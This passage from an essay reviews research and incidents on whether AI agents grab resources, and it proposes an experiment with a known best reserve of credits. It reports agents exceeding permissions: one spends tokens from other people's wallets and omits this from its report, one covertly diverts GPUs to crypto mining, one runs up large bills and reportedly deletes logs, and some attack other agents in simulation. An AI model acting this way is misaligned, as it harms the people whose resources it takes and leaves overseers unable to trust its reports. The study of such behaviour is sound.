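Other tests check for the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks on subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and copying oneself. A second model judges whether each answer contains that sort of reasoning.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers released from different stages of training. The later stages used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check. If training a model to achieve results pushes it towards instrumental goals, the rate should rise during these stages.

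The rate was 25.0% before the last two kinds of training, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and ended at 11.8%. For a larger version of the model, it started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour, but it's only weak evidence about hoarding. None of the six categories covers accumulating resources, and solving a maths problem doesn't usually require any. Alparslan and colleagues classed 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, which may encourage alarming answers, though they found that tone didn't explain the overall pattern. At the peak, two judging models agreed on only 55% of the answers. The models also only wrote about actions such as copying themselves and didn't carry them out.

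### Taking what a task requires

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested actions instead. It gave ten models seven realistic jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, a cloud service was about to slow down because its team was short of credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent could get more computing power by using an account that wasn't assigned to it. Other shortcuts involved keeping a machine running or leaving hidden notes for later. The prompts described the jobs without suggesting the shortcuts.

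The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210.

The most relevant comparison for hoarding is between the two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it would help with the job and about 0.5% when it wouldn't. This suggests that they took it partly because it was useful, as Goal Pursuit requires. However, the figures combine all seven shortcuts, so they don't show how agents treat money or computing power in particular.

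The amount an agent takes can also show whether it is hoarding. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from the other team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Neither agent built up a reserve, but the jobs were short, so neither had much reason to.

A real incident at OpenAI follows the same pattern. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked an internal research model to get a cryptocurrency trading app running on a test network. The model needed tokens to pay the network's fees, and the prompt gave it neither tokens nor permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallets whose passwords were public, found one with enough to cover the fees, and used it. The model left this out of its final report,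 and OpenAI discovered the spending three months later.

The case is mild as evidence about accumulation, because the tokens had little real value and the reporting describes no attempt to take more than the fees. It is more worrying as evidence about restraint, because the model considered whether it had permission and then decided the spending was acceptable anyway.

### Acquisition that the task did not require

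The most striking case is an agent called ROME, which a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training to write software. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a firewall raised alarms about the training servers. The researchers first suspected an intruder, but the flagged traffic kept coinciding with times when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to mining cryptocurrency.

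No prompt had asked the agent to mine cryptocurrency, and the task didn't require it. The agent seems to have gathered money for no assigned purpose, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presents the mining as a "side hustle". But the technical report gives no rate for the mining, no amount earned and no sign that the agent had a use for the proceeds.

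Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a way of pursuing a higher reward in training. It isn't clear how mining could have raised the reward, since the task didn't require it. Another possibility is that the agent was imitating human intruders, who often mine cryptocurrency on the cloud servers they break into. Many people have written about this online, so an agent exploring a server might have continued in the same way without wanting money. The case would be much stronger evidence for convergence if the agent had later spent its earnings on something that helped with its work.

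Some agents have used far more computing power than a job needed. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent rented five large servers to scan a small hobbyists' network, a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in a day, though Amazon later reduced it to $1,894.

The servers were clearly excessive for the person who had to pay for them, but perhaps not for the agent. If its instructions mentioned the scan but not the cost, bigger servers might help, and the agent had no reason to consider any drawback. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps gathering resources for the same reason.

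*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to check an app's interface and launched 826 additional tasks, using an estimated $78,000 of computing. It expanded the job to include the app's login system and release preparations. The agent was more like Parkinson's official, whose assistants all find something to do, than like a miser, because it used the computing power as it went along and kept none in reserve.

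We can't tell from these incidents how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's public list had 19 cases of misaligned behaviour by October 2026, but we can't turn that into a rate without knowing how many runs had no such behaviour. People are also more likely to write about an agent that runs up a huge bill than one that rents a $5 server.

### Agents that saved, shared or gave money away

Agents in simulated economies can keep resources for longer. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a grid where they had to find energy, used some every turn and died if they ran out. The prompt included the rules but no instruction to survive.

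In one version with plenty of energy, reproducing required 150 units. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough, but a substantial minority saved much more first. The surplus could keep them alive after reproducing, since a parent that uses its last unit dies. In another version, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring. Moving uses more energy than staying still, so the explorers were drawing on their reserves rather than protecting them.

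The models differed much more when energy was scarce. With two agents close to death and no energy to find, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, the two Gemini models did so in 50%, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in only 16.7%. These percentages suggest only six trials per model, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But energy was equally useful in both versions, so its usefulness doesn't easily explain the effect of the word "game". The effect looks more like something learned from how people behave in games and in emergencies.

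An agent can end up with less of a resource by taking too much of it early. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) had five language-model agents share a lake whose fish could recover each month if enough were left. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, although an agent that wanted as many fish as possible would have taken fewer at the start. Across this scenario and two similar ones, about a shared pasture and pollution, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers attributed the failures largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their choices.

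Anthropic's Project Vend (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's office, with instructions to make a profit. The model lost money. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It probably failed because it lacked business skill and was too eager to please. Newer models later did better. An agent's failure to accumulate resources can therefore be weak evidence about its goals, just as a poor family's empty bank account doesn't show that the family has no wish to save.

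### An experiment with a known best reserve

None of these studies gives an agent a long job, an uncertain future and a resource it can store at a known cost. Researchers who ran such an experiment could ask the same five questions about AI agents as about institutions, with the advantage of knowing exactly how much of the resource was enough.

Suppose an agent does a job for 60 simulated days. Each morning it can collect as many computing credits as it likes. On half the nights, an emergency requires 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 credits, all equally likely, and the job's score falls by one point for every credit the agent lacks. Each credit stored overnight lowers the score by 0.22 points.

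The thirtieth credit is useful in three emergencies out of five, which means on 30% of nights, so it saves 0.3 points on average and is worth storing. The thirty-first is useful on only 20% of nights and isn't. The best reserve is therefore 30. Changing the risk and the cost of storage changes the answer:

| Chance of an emergency each night | Best reserve if storage costs 0.22 | Best reserve if storage costs 0.12 |
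|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30 | 40 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

An agent that saves as a precaution should roughly follow this table and stop collecting when it reaches the target. Storage should also be free in some runs, so that the agent has no reason either to stop at 50 or to continue. A stock of 5,000 in those runs would show a habit of collecting, but not that the habit would persist if storage cost anything. The researchers could test that by raising the price gradually.

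To test convergence, researchers should give agents different jobs, such as translating an archive, running a shop and planning hospital shifts, and set the scoring so that the best reserve of credits is the same in each. They should also include a job that credits don't help with, because an agent that collects credits there can't be doing it for the sake of the job.

In some runs, the agent should know which day is the last, and it would get one more chance to collect credits, at the usual price for storage, after the final night on which an emergency could happen. Other runs should have no announced end. To test whose aims the reserve serves, leftover credits could go back to the user in some runs and to another copy of the agent in others. If the agent saves more when its copy will inherit the credits, the user's job doesn't fully explain the saving.

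The prompt shouldn't recommend saving or mention greed. It should describe the credits as money in some runs, food in others and blue tokens in the rest, because the name would affect how much the agent hoards only if it had learned the habit from people. After each run, the researchers should ask the agent to calculate the best reserve. If the agent gets the answer wrong, it may have hoarded by mistake, and they could correct it and run the test again. They should also repeat the experiment on copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and treat even a thousand runs of one model as evidence about that model only.

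A last version could test Tarsney's prediction by letting the agent buy control of the whole simulation, including the credits of other agents with different jobs. The purchase's chance of success would vary from 5% to 95%, and failure would end the agent's own job. Most agents should refuse at 5%. If agents with many different jobs start buying as the odds improve, even though their own jobs are going reasonably well, they probably held back earlier because the odds were poor. If they still refuse at 95%, they may value something the points don't measure, such as the other agents' work or the user's permission, or they may have guessed they were in a test.
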